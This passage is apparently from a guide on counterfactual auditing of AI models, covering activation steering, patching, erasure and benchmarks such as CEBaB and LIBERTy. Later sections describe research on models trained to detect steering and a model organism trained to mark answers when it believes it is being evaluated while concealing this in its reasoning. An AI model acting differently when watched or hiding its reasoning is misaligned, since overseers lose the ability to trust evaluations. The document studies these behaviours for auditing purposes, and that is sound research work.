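An auditor can remove one sound from a mixed recording exactly if they have kept the separate recordings. A digital recording is a list of numbers, one for each instant, and mixing two recordings means adding their numbers. If a caller's voice has the value 0.30 at one instant and a barking dog has 0.12, the mixture has 0.42. Leaving out the dog gives exactly 0.30, and the same holds at every other instant. Removing a dog from a photograph is less exact, because the dog hides whatever is behind it and the auditor has to invent the missing part.

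An edit of this kind passes the tests of composition, effectiveness and reversibility without error. It also has no identifiability problem, because the auditor knows what the mixture contained. But it requires sounds that were recorded separately. If one microphone picked up the caller and the dog together, software can only estimate which part of the sound belongs to each.

Processing applied after the edit can introduce other differences between the two versions. Many systems adjust the volume of a whole recording automatically, so removing loud barking makes the voice louder. Compressed formats such as MP3 also discard different details of the voice depending on what other sounds cover it. The auditor can store both versions uncompressed at a fixed volume, or put both through the deployed system's processing and count the side effects as part of the barking's effect in practice.

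The method can remove a whole source from a recording, but it can't isolate a speaker's accent, age or apparent gender, because these aren't on separate tracks. In the experiment on Hispanic voters, one actor recorded every version of the speech, which kept the voice the same but couldn't guarantee the same pace and warmth in each take. Software that converts one voice into another avoids the second take, but it is a generator, so correlations in its training data can cause a change in one attribute to alter others, as with generated faces.

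Even an exact removal answers a narrow question, because it shows the effect of one particular clip. An auditor who wants to know how barking affects a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency might add three different barks to the same calls, with these invented results:

| Clip | Change in urgency score |
|---|---|
| Small dog, short bark | 0 |
| Large dog, continuous barking | −8 |
| Distant dog | +2 |

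The average is −2, but an auditor who used only the large dog would report −8, and one who used only the distant dog would report an effect in the opposite direction. If the effects of different clips have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over *k* randomly chosen clips has a standard error of at least 5/√*k*, however many calls the auditor uses. That is 5 points with one clip and 1 point with 25. An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about barking in general therefore has to sample clips as carefully as calls and calculate the uncertainty across both.

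## Can the attribute be changed inside the model instead?

Editing the accent in a recording or the tone of a letter can easily change something else, because neither is separate from the rest of the input. An auditor with access to a model's internals can instead leave the input alone and change how the model represents it.

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its *activation*, written *h* below. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The last token's final activation determines the model's next word.

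Many attributes correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. To estimate the direction, an auditor runs the model on contrasting examples and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = average *h* with the attribute − average *h* without it

Activation steering then adds a multiple of this *steering vector* during a run:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence in its own answers. They took the average activation for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". They scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the activations' length and set the strength *α* to 2 or 5. Adding the vector just after an answer raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence.

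### Steering, patching and erasure

*Patching* replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a model completing "The Colosseum is in" while a researcher patches in an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. A researcher can also patch only the part of the activation that lies along one direction.

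*Erasure* removes the part of a model's activations that lies along a direction, so that inputs no longer differ along that direction. Karvonen and Marks used erasure to reduce the race and gender gaps they had found in résumé screening.

To illustrate the differences, suppose each activation has only two numbers, with *h* = (3, 1), *v* = (1, 0), and the other input's activation equal to (−1, 4).

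| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Steering with *α* = 2 | (5, 1) |
| Patching the whole activation | (−1, 4) |
| Patching only along *v* | (−1, 1) |
| Erasing *v* | (0, 1) |

Steering adds the same amount to the component along *v* whatever its original value, and can push it past any value that a real input produces. Patching along *v* sets the component to a value from a real run. Erasure compares the original run with one in which the information about the attribute is missing, so it doesn't turn a member of one group into a member of the other.

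All of these methods keep the visible input fixed, which avoids unintended edits such as a rewriter correcting the spelling or an image generator adding earrings. Steering can also change things that the input doesn't state, such as the model's confidence in its answer. But the auditor needs to know whether *v* represents only the attribute.

A difference of averages includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of examples. If an auditor estimates a direction for age from letters by pensioners and students, and the pensioners write more formally, then *v* is partly a direction for formality. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this problem by using only correct answers, so the two sets didn't differ in correctness. They also had a language model check that no answer contained words such as "maybe", because such words could have made *v* a direction for cautious wording.

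Estimating *v* from paired inputs cancels more of the unwanted differences, but anything else that changes along with the attribute in those pairs becomes part of *v*. Tripathy and Buckmann derived their steering vector for race from typically Black and white names. In a model that associates Black names with lower status, such a vector would also encode status, so steering doesn't avoid the difficulties of choosing a cue.

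### States that no input produces

Even a direction that carries only the attribute can take a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for patching with a simple example. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius *r* around a centre *c*. Two of them are *c* + (*r*, 0) and *c* + (0, *r*). A researcher who takes the first number from one and the second number from the other gets *c* + (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

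√(*r*² + *r*²) = √2 × *r* ≈ 1.41*r*

so it lies well outside the disc, although both of its numbers came from natural activations. Not every mixture does this. Combining the other two numbers gives *c* itself. But the researchers also prove that, among shapes without dents or holes, only a box aligned with the coordinates keeps every possible mixture inside.

They then measured the problem in language models for three common methods:

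- adding the difference between two averages, as in steering
- rebuilding activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned features
- *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a program to find the part of an activation that a researcher must patch to get the intended output

Grant and colleagues calculated how far, on average, each method's altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones they were meant to imitate. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the same measure taken between natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods, because some differences are harmless.

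A departure *d* is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and *Wd* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *d*) = *Wh*, and everything that follows is the same. A harmful departure changes the output through parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

The researchers' example is a small network that adds up three units and outputs "A" if the total is positive. It has two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input, and the researchers steer the B inputs by adding the average difference between the classes.

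| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to "A" for both kinds of B. For the second kind, it works through unit 1, which some real A inputs also activate. For the first kind, it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. When the researchers moved that steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, unit 3 switched off and the total fell back to zero. An auditor who saw only the answers would think steering had worked equally well in both cases.

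An auditor can also miss a harmful departure if it has no visible effect in the contexts they test. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a number supplied by the context. The steered B input gave the answer "A" when that number was below 0.75. At 0.9 it gave "C", which no natural input would have done. A steering vector that seems to work on short loan files might therefore have a different effect on files with a long employment history.

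As a partial remedy, the researchers added a penalty to DAS training for patched activations that stray from the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. The researchers caution that closer activations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

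### When part of a state does more than the whole

Makelov and colleagues had already shown how patching along a direction can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. For example, another activation might contain two numbers. The first differs between inputs, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for every input, so the researchers call it *dormant*. Input A gives (2, 0) and input B gives (0, 0).

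Copying A's whole activation into the run on B gives (2, 0), and the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). A's activation extends 1.41 along it and B's extends 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The original model neither stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal nor uses it there, but a researcher could easily conclude from this result that it does both.

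The researchers used DAS to find such a direction in a real model that was completing sentences by working out which of two named people receives something. The direction was effective, but it was in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to this task. The researchers also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the relevant information, and confirmed this with further experiments, so the problem doesn't affect every patch along a direction.

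*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a simple control for patching along a direction, which is to copy the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. Copying the whole activation doesn't require searching for an effective direction, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. Across six small models, directions found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, copying the whole activation of a single verb moved the model's answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did, while patching along the direction found by DAS moved it 86% as far.

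A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the remainder has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-number example, patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), gives (1, −1). This lowers the second number by 1, which cancels the increase of 1 from the first diagonal, so copying the whole activation has no effect.

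The usual training objective for DAS rewards a larger effect, so the search favours directions that leave out the rest of the activation when it opposes that effect. When the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. A plain difference of averages, which involves no search, had about 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation in the tasks where they could compare the two. That is reassuring for auditors who estimate *v* this way. But the experiment moved each activation along the direction only as far as the other input's value, and steering often goes much further.

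### Does the model use the new value?

A steering vector can change an answer by changing what the model represents or by pushing directly towards that answer. Suppose a model is adding numbers and has reached 7. If someone changes its internal total to 9, it should give 12 when the next number is 3 and 14 when the next number is 5. A vector that only favours the answer "12" would fail when the next number is 5.

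Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves, so the model had to keep track of it. The researchers reversed that part in the activation and left the text unchanged. They knew the rules, so they could calculate which state should come next if the model worked from the reversed value.

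In their main model, the next state followed the reversed value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in an activation from a run that had continued differently, and the model mostly followed the current move rather than the old continuation. The edit had therefore changed a stored value, which the researchers call a *register*, that the model later used.

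Ordinary steering gave a different result. The researchers used *function vectors*, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected model components over many examples of a task. A prompt for translation contained ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the translations stood beside the wrong words. Adding the function vector while the model processed the shuffled prompt made the correct translation of the new word more likely.

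If steering restored the activation that the correct prompt produces, then copying in that activation should also work. Steering should also still work when the vector is scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The researchers tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. Llama 3.1 8B translated words, and Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying the correct activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

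| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they didn't restore the natural activation at that layer. The researchers copied only the last token's activation, so the correct prompt's information could still lie in other tokens or be spread over several layers. They also chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common such long vectors are.

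The last two rows matter for choosing a control. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the function vector, while a random vector had a much weaker effect. Using only the random vector as a control would therefore make the function vector look more specific to its task than it is. An auditor who steers a model towards "Black applicant" should also steer it with equally long vectors for unrelated attributes, such as the applicant's favourite sport. If those vectors lower approvals just as much, the effect isn't specific to race.

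Shih and colleagues distinguish three claims that need increasingly strong evidence:

- *The vector changes the output directly.* It is enough to add the vector at the model's final layer and observe the answer.
- *Later computation responds to the vector.* The researcher has to add it earlier and show that the model's behavior changes.
- *The vector changes a value that the model computes with.* The researcher has to vary the next step and show that each result follows from the new value.

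Most audited attributes have no known rule for the next step, but an auditor can supply one. Suppose a prompt says that customers over 65 receive a printed form in England and a phone call in Scotland. A model steered towards old age should choose the form for a customer in England and the call for one in Scotland. A vector that only makes the model less helpful wouldn't produce that pattern. Passing the test would show that the model now treats the customer as older, though it could also be treating the customer as poorer.

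### Following the curve of natural states

Steering moves an activation in a straight line, but natural activations may lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop, with the days in order. A straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the loop's interior, where there are no natural activations.

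*Manifold steering* fits a smooth curve through the averages and moves along it. As the researchers moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. The researchers also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives without steering. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, they strayed about 2.8 times less with manifold steering than with the straight line.

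Following the curve is most useful to an auditor for a graded attribute such as age. The midpoint of a straight path from 36 to 91 may not represent a 60-year-old, so a strange decision there would be weak evidence about how the model treats 60-year-olds. The method helps less with an attribute that has two values, because the straight and curved paths in the experiment began and ended at the same averages. It also replaces the activation with a point on the fitted curve, which can remove other details of the input, such as the applicant's income in a loan audit.

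The researcher also has to label the examples, put the values in order and decide whether they form a loop or an open line. Race and tone have no such order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes these requirements by training a network to learn which activations lead to similar outputs, though it still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days. The method reached the intended answer in all four tasks. Its paths were more natural than the alternatives for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible values.

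### Checking size and similarity

A simpler safeguard is to measure how much steering changes the activation. Kumaran and colleagues used two measures. *Cosine similarity* is 1 if two activations point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The *norm ratio* is the length of the altered activation divided by the length of the original. They compared both with the natural variation between activations from different questions.

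At strength 2, the steered activation had a similarity of 0.999 to the original, within the range of 0.998 to 1.000 that covers the middle 90% of natural pairs. At strength 5, the similarity fell to 0.992 in one direction and 0.994 in the other, lower than for at least 95% of natural pairs. The paper's conclusion that all its interventions stayed within natural variation is therefore true of the activations' lengths but not of their similarity at strength 5, so the results at strength 2 are safer evidence.

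Passing these checks doesn't prove that only the attribute changed. The natural pairs came from different questions with different answers, yet their activations had a similarity of at least 0.998 in most cases. So a change that replaced everything encoded in the activation about one question with information about another could also pass.

The measures also don't depend on what a vector represents. Suppose an activation has length 100, and an auditor adds a vector of length 6 at a right angle to it. The similarity is

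100 ÷ √(100² + 6²) ≈ 0.998

whether the vector stands for race, income or both. And a change that is small compared with the whole activation can be large compared with the attribute's natural effect. If changing the applicant's race in the text moved the activation by only 0.5, a vector of length 6 would be 12 times too long and still pass. Shih and colleagues avoid this by comparing the vector with the difference between two matched inputs.

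Kumaran and colleagues had better evidence from two other controls. Steering the next token changed its activation by a similar amount but had no effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result. They also patched activations between questions. When a high-confidence question received the activation from a low-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell. An activation from another high-confidence question with a different answer had little effect. This second patch is equivalent to a sham edit, and comparing the two shows that the patched activation carried information about confidence.

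An auditor of a loan model could copy activations between applicants of the same race and between applicants of different races. Each copied activation would be natural because it came from a real applicant's file, but it could also encode that applicant's income. The auditor would therefore need to match the two sets of source applicants on income and every other feature that might affect the decision.

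### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Steering changes a model's activations without changing the text, and a model can learn to detect that change. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect whether a vector had been added and identify the concept it represented. On 121 concepts that had not appeared in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and identified the right concept for 71.2%. None of the seven produced a false positive on unsteered inputs. Before training, no model had detected more than 8.1% of the vectors.

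The trained models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector rather than steering in general. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of vectors made the same way as those in training, but 9% or less of vectors that pointed in very different directions. It also correctly reported no concept for 94% of random vectors of the same length. Random vectors are therefore a poor control if the auditor suspects that a model is reacting to being steered, because the model may detect the real vector but not the random one.

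Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions and succeeded 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after it. The rate rose partly because the untrained models more often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as a success. The training also damaged Gemma's general abilities, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%.

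These results show that an auditor can't assume steering will go undetected, especially if the developer has reason to make the model behave well under audit. They don't suggest that the untrained models could usually detect it.

### What a steering test measures

A steering test compares the model's output on *x* with and without a change to an activation. An obvious objection is that applicants supply only inputs, so the comparison tests a representation rather than the model's response to a real case.

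In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage audit, swapping names left almost no gap, while strong steering reversed nearly every approval. Both results could be correct. Suppose an applicant's score is 70, the model approves at 50 or above, and each unit of *v* lowers the score by 6. If a Black name moves the activation by 0.3 units, the score falls to 68.2 and the model still approves. Steering by 4 units lowers the score from 70 to 46, and the model denies the application. A report based only on the steering test would greatly exaggerate the effect of a Black name on the model's decisions.

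But auditors sometimes want to test the representation. A name is a weak cue for many models, so a name swap can miss a bias that a stronger cue would trigger. Steering can help auditors find where to look for such a bias. Other attributes are hard to convey in text without making it strange. For example, people who write to an assistant about a friend rarely add that the friend is a real person, so a prompt that says so may be off-distribution. Steering can change whether the model represents the friend as real without adding that sentence. A developer who plans to erase a direction also needs to know what the model does with it.

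The two kinds of evidence are easier to connect if the auditor measures how far real inputs move the activation along *v*, then steers by that amount and by larger amounts. An effect that appears at the natural size could occur in deployment, provided the other controls rule out a hidden pathway. An effect that appears only at ten times that size is a reason to look for inputs that move the activation that far. If the auditor finds none, the result shows only what steering can make the model do. Even at the natural size, agreement with the paired inputs doesn't prove either method right, since a vector estimated from names can have the same faults as the names. A direct check requires a model whose response to the attribute is already known, such as one that researchers have trained to react to a chosen trigger.

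## Which method comes closest when the true effect is known?

An auditor can rank editing and steering methods only on cases where the true effect is known. Such cases are rare because nobody can observe the text that an author would have written if one thing had been different. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, call this a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference.

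To have a known effect to compare against, some researchers collect edits that people have checked and treat those as correct. Others generate texts from known equations or train a model to respond to an attribute in a known way. Edits by language models came closest to the effects of human edits, but matched texts came closest when the researchers had written the equations.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

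*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowd workers edited each review to change its opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance and tried to keep everything else constant. In a simplified example from the paper, the waiter in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes friendly. Other edits removed an opinion altogether. Five people labelled the opinions in each of the resulting 15,089 texts, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

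The benchmark tests how well a method predicts the effect of a human edit on a model that rates reviews from one to five stars. Here *f(x)* is a list of five probabilities, one per rating. If *x′* is the human edit and *e* is the method's estimate of the effect, then

error = the sum of Dist(*f(x′)* − *f(x)*, *e*) over all pairs, ÷ *n*

Abraham and colleagues measured the distance in three ways, which can give very different results. For example, with only three ratings, the human edit might change their probabilities by (0.5, 0.1, −0.6).

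| Estimate | Straight-line distance | Difference in size | Difference in direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.3) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) | 1.57 | 0 | 2 |

The upper estimate has the right direction but is half the size of the true effect. The lower estimate is the right size, so an auditor who looked only at size would consider it perfect, even though it has the opposite direction to the true effect.

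*Matching*, the simplest method in the comparison, did best overall. To estimate the effect of better service, it finds another customer's review that praises the service and otherwise expresses the same opinions as the original, then compares the model's ratings of the two. Most of the more elaborate methods, including several that examine or change the model's internal representations, did worse. One that erases a concept from those representations tied with matching, but only on the direction of the effect.

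The comparison wasn't quite even, because matching used the requested new opinion and the representation-based methods did not. Erasure can estimate only what happens when a review stops mentioning the service. It therefore gives the same estimate for changing bad service to good as for removing the complaint, and it can't be right about both when their effects differ. In the BERT model that Abraham and colleagues tested, the first edit raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars and the second raised it by 0.89.

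Representation-based methods can do much better with training. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a copy of the rating model to predict how the original would respond to an edited review. In one version, the copy received the edit only as a change to part of its internal state. This version achieved state-of-the-art results on CEBaB, whether the training pairs were human edits or matched reviews. However, the auditor has to train a new copy for each model and then rely on that copy's predictions.

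### Machine edits against matched reviews

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used the same benchmark to compare matched reviews with edits by language models. They also trained a new matcher to prefer reviews that resemble valid edits of the original. These errors are averages over five rating models and the three distances.

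| Text compared with the original | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review chosen by the new matcher | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same other opinions | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random real review with the requested opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

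Machine edits clearly came closest to the true effect. Matching on opinions, the best method in the original study, was only moderately better than picking a review at random, because two reviews with the same opinions of food, service, noise and ambiance can still differ in length, tone and other ways. Averaging over several matches cancels some of these differences. With the new matcher, averaging more matches reduced the error up to about twenty matches and then increased it, because later matches resembled the original less.

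Matching did badly mainly because the matcher searched a pool of only about 700 reviews, which didn't contain the right one. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the matcher's error fell to 0.09, lower than any machine editor's. An auditor with millions of real files might therefore get much better matches.

The human edits also reflect their editors' habits. The best machine editor was trained on edits by CEBaB's crowd workers and scored against other edits from the same project, so its lead over ChatGPT may come partly from familiarity with how those workers edit. An error of zero isn't a realistic target, because a second person given the same task would have written a different edit.

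Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets, changing the writer's apparent age, gender or job. The average error was 0.39 for ChatGPT's edits and 0.59 for the best matcher's choices. But GPT-4 had written the reference edits, so the test favoured an editor from the same developer. For example, GPT-4 made one writer sound like a farmer by placing her in the fields. An editor that used the same stereotype would score well even if farmers don't tweet like that.

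### Texts generated from known equations

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoided human references by specifying how each text comes about. They wrote causal models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses, patients' descriptions of their symptoms and job applicants' personal statements. In the nurses' model, one equation assigns a department:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + *u*, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

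Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, race is a code from 0 to 3, and *u* is random noise. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. For a Black nurse (race code 0) with *u* = 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7 if the nurse is a man, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. If the nurse is a woman, the total is 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care.

GPT-4o then writes the interview from these values, a template and a few invented facts about the nurse. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers change the gender and recompute everything that depends on it, but keep the noise, template and facts the same. They then have GPT-4o write the interview again at temperature zero. They know the true effect because they control every step.

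Researchers scored each method on the error in its estimates and on whether it ranked effects in the right order. For example, if changing an applicant's race affects a model more than changing their age, the method should estimate a larger effect for race. Random guesses would get about half of these comparisons right.

| Method | Error | Share in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
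| Matching on the other concepts | 0.44 to 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure, on the symptom descriptions only | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Erasure did about as poorly as Gemini's edits on the symptom descriptions, where Gemini's edits had an error of 0.67, though the researchers tested erasure on fewer models. Erasure looks worst overall, but the researchers could apply it only to those texts.

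Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of reference. People and language models both change as little of a text as possible when they edit it, so the models' edits resemble CEBaB's human-written references. LIBERTy's references follow equations that Gemini was not given, so it had no basis for moving this particular nurse from psychiatry to intensive care when it edited the text to make the nurse a woman.

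The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors tried to hold everything else equal, whereas LIBERTy lets a change to one concept alter the concepts it influences. Even a perfect edit that changed only the nurse's gender would count as an error in LIBERTy because it leaves the department unchanged. But this can't explain the whole reversal, because matching on the other concepts also holds the department fixed, and it still beat Gemini's edits. The researchers also compared four prompts for Gemini on the personal statements. Telling it to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.57 from the main comparison's prompt, which allowed consequences to change.

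Part of Gemini's disadvantage may be a side effect of having a different model edit the text. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the matched texts, so those pairs share a style, while pairs with a Gemini edit mix two models' styles. Rewriting each text twice would have shown how much this mattered.

The winning matcher had an advantage too, because it was a DeBERTa model (a small language model) trained to predict the same outcome as the audited models. When the audited model was also a DeBERTa trained on that task, the matcher's error was 0.16. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for Gemini's edits and between 0.52 and 0.59 for the other matching methods. An auditor of a general-purpose language model should therefore expect a much smaller benefit than the averages suggest.

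A similar matcher failed on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues trained one to predict star ratings, and its error was 0.66, the same as random matching. Such a matcher learns to place reviews with the same rating close together. When it is used to find a review with better service, it may pick one with the same rating as the original, which would hide the effect of the service. So even the ranking of matching methods differs between the two benchmarks.

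LIBERTy's answers are exact only for the process that the researchers specified, and that process includes GPT-4o's wording. In one published pair, a male nurse called James becomes a woman who appears in the transcript only as "Nurse". An auditor would call the missing name an off-target change, but LIBERTy counts it as part of the effect of gender. Human readers found 98% of the intended concept values in the nurse interviews they checked, but only 85% in the personal statements, so some reference pairs may not convey the intended change.

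Matching is also likely to do worse on real text. In LIBERTy, a nurse states her race and age when the interviewer asks, and a model with eight concepts covers everything the researchers deliberately varied. A real cover letter may convey class through dozens of small choices that nobody has listed.

### A model trained to mark tests

Neither benchmark compares edits with activation steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison possible. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. This one writes the section sign (§) in its answer when it treats the input as a test.

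The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that follow this rule. They trained it further not to mention the sign or the test in its reasoning. They then tried to change whether it treated an input as a test. In some runs, they added a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's message. In others, they used a steering vector made from 16 pairs of sentences, such as one saying the model is talking to a real user and one saying it is talking to an evaluator. The table gives the share of answers with the sign.

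| Change | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real users' chats (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Told it is undergoing evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Told it is deployed for a customer | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Told it is not being evaluated | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

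Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that prompts worked better than steering holds for the best prompts, but steering towards deployment reduced the sign more than the deployment prompt did on all 14 sets of inputs they compared. Stronger steering might have reduced the sign further while weakening the model's abilities. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the chosen strength cut the sign from 98% of answers to 47% and barely affected accuracy. A slightly higher strength cut it to 30%, but accuracy fell by 7 points.

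The deployment prompt was weak because being deployed doesn't rule out being tested. A company that bought a model may well benchmark it, so a multiple-choice exam question still looks like a test. "You are not currently being evaluated" directly contradicts that reading. Auditors can make the same mistake with other attributes if their edit suggests a new value without excluding the old one. For example, adding a job to an applicant's file doesn't establish that they aren't a student, because many students work.

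The best wording for a prompt didn't make the best steering vector, so a prompt's success doesn't show which direction to steer in. The researchers built another vector from the sentences saying that the model is, or is not, being evaluated. At the best setting they found for it, the sign still appeared in 80.5% of answers to the yes-or-no questions, compared with 76.0% for the vector based on real users and evaluators.

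Steering along a direction can also work when the model's own variation lies along other directions. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether activations along the main steering vector predicted which unsteered answers would contain the sign. Just before the model began to reason, the vector's median score across four sets of inputs was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance. Steering with this vector could still change how often the sign appeared. This fits the earlier warning that steering can act through a route that natural inputs don't use.

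These results rank the methods by how far they move the output, not by accuracy. In CEBaB and LIBERTy, a method can score worse by predicting too large an effect. Here, a larger change counts as better, on the assumption that a successful edit should make the sign appear in close to 0% or 100% of runs. A prompt might do that by changing the model's belief about the situation, or only by suppressing the sign. The sign is also an imperfect record of that belief. In one set of tool-use tasks, the model wrote it in only 6.3% of runs even after being told that it was under evaluation.

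### Trained-in behavior and natural behavior

Training can make a behavior unusually easy to find inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that training on a narrow goal left much stronger traces in their activations than ordinary training would be expected to leave. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that an obvious trace gives an unfair advantage to some methods that read activations. It proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the organism's reasoning from the original model's, and how much of the training goal someone could decode from the difference between the two models' activations.

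Such traces would probably have helped steering less in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment than in others, because they built their vectors from the original model, which had never learned the rule. The training more clearly favored prompts. The invented documents explicitly state the rule in terms of whether the model believes it is being evaluated, and some training examples contained the same prompt that later raised the sign's rate to 94% on harmful requests. The prompt denying an evaluation did not appear in those examples, but it still refers to the rule's condition in almost the same words.

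A hiring model that treats older applicants worse has no such rule. It may have picked up the tendency from millions of examples, none of which mentions age as a reason. Telling it that an applicant is 30 might have little effect if the rest of the file still reads like a 60-year-old's career. To test that case, researchers would need a model organism that learned its bias from biased decisions instead of from a description of the bias, and whose training data included plenty of unrelated material to keep the traces weak.

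## What can be held fixed in a dialogue or an agent's run?

In a dialogue, a model's replies become part of its later input, so an auditor who edits an early message has to decide what to do with everything after it.

In this invented example, a customer writes to a shop's assistant, which is a language model. The assistant asks what is wrong (turn 1), and the customer replies that a kettle arrived cracked and politely asks for help (turn 2). The assistant thanks the customer for being so patient and asks for a photo (turn 3). The customer sends one and adds that there is no hurry (turn 4). The assistant confirms a refund (turn 5), and the customer thanks it warmly (turn 6). In turn 7, the assistant decides whether to add a voucher.

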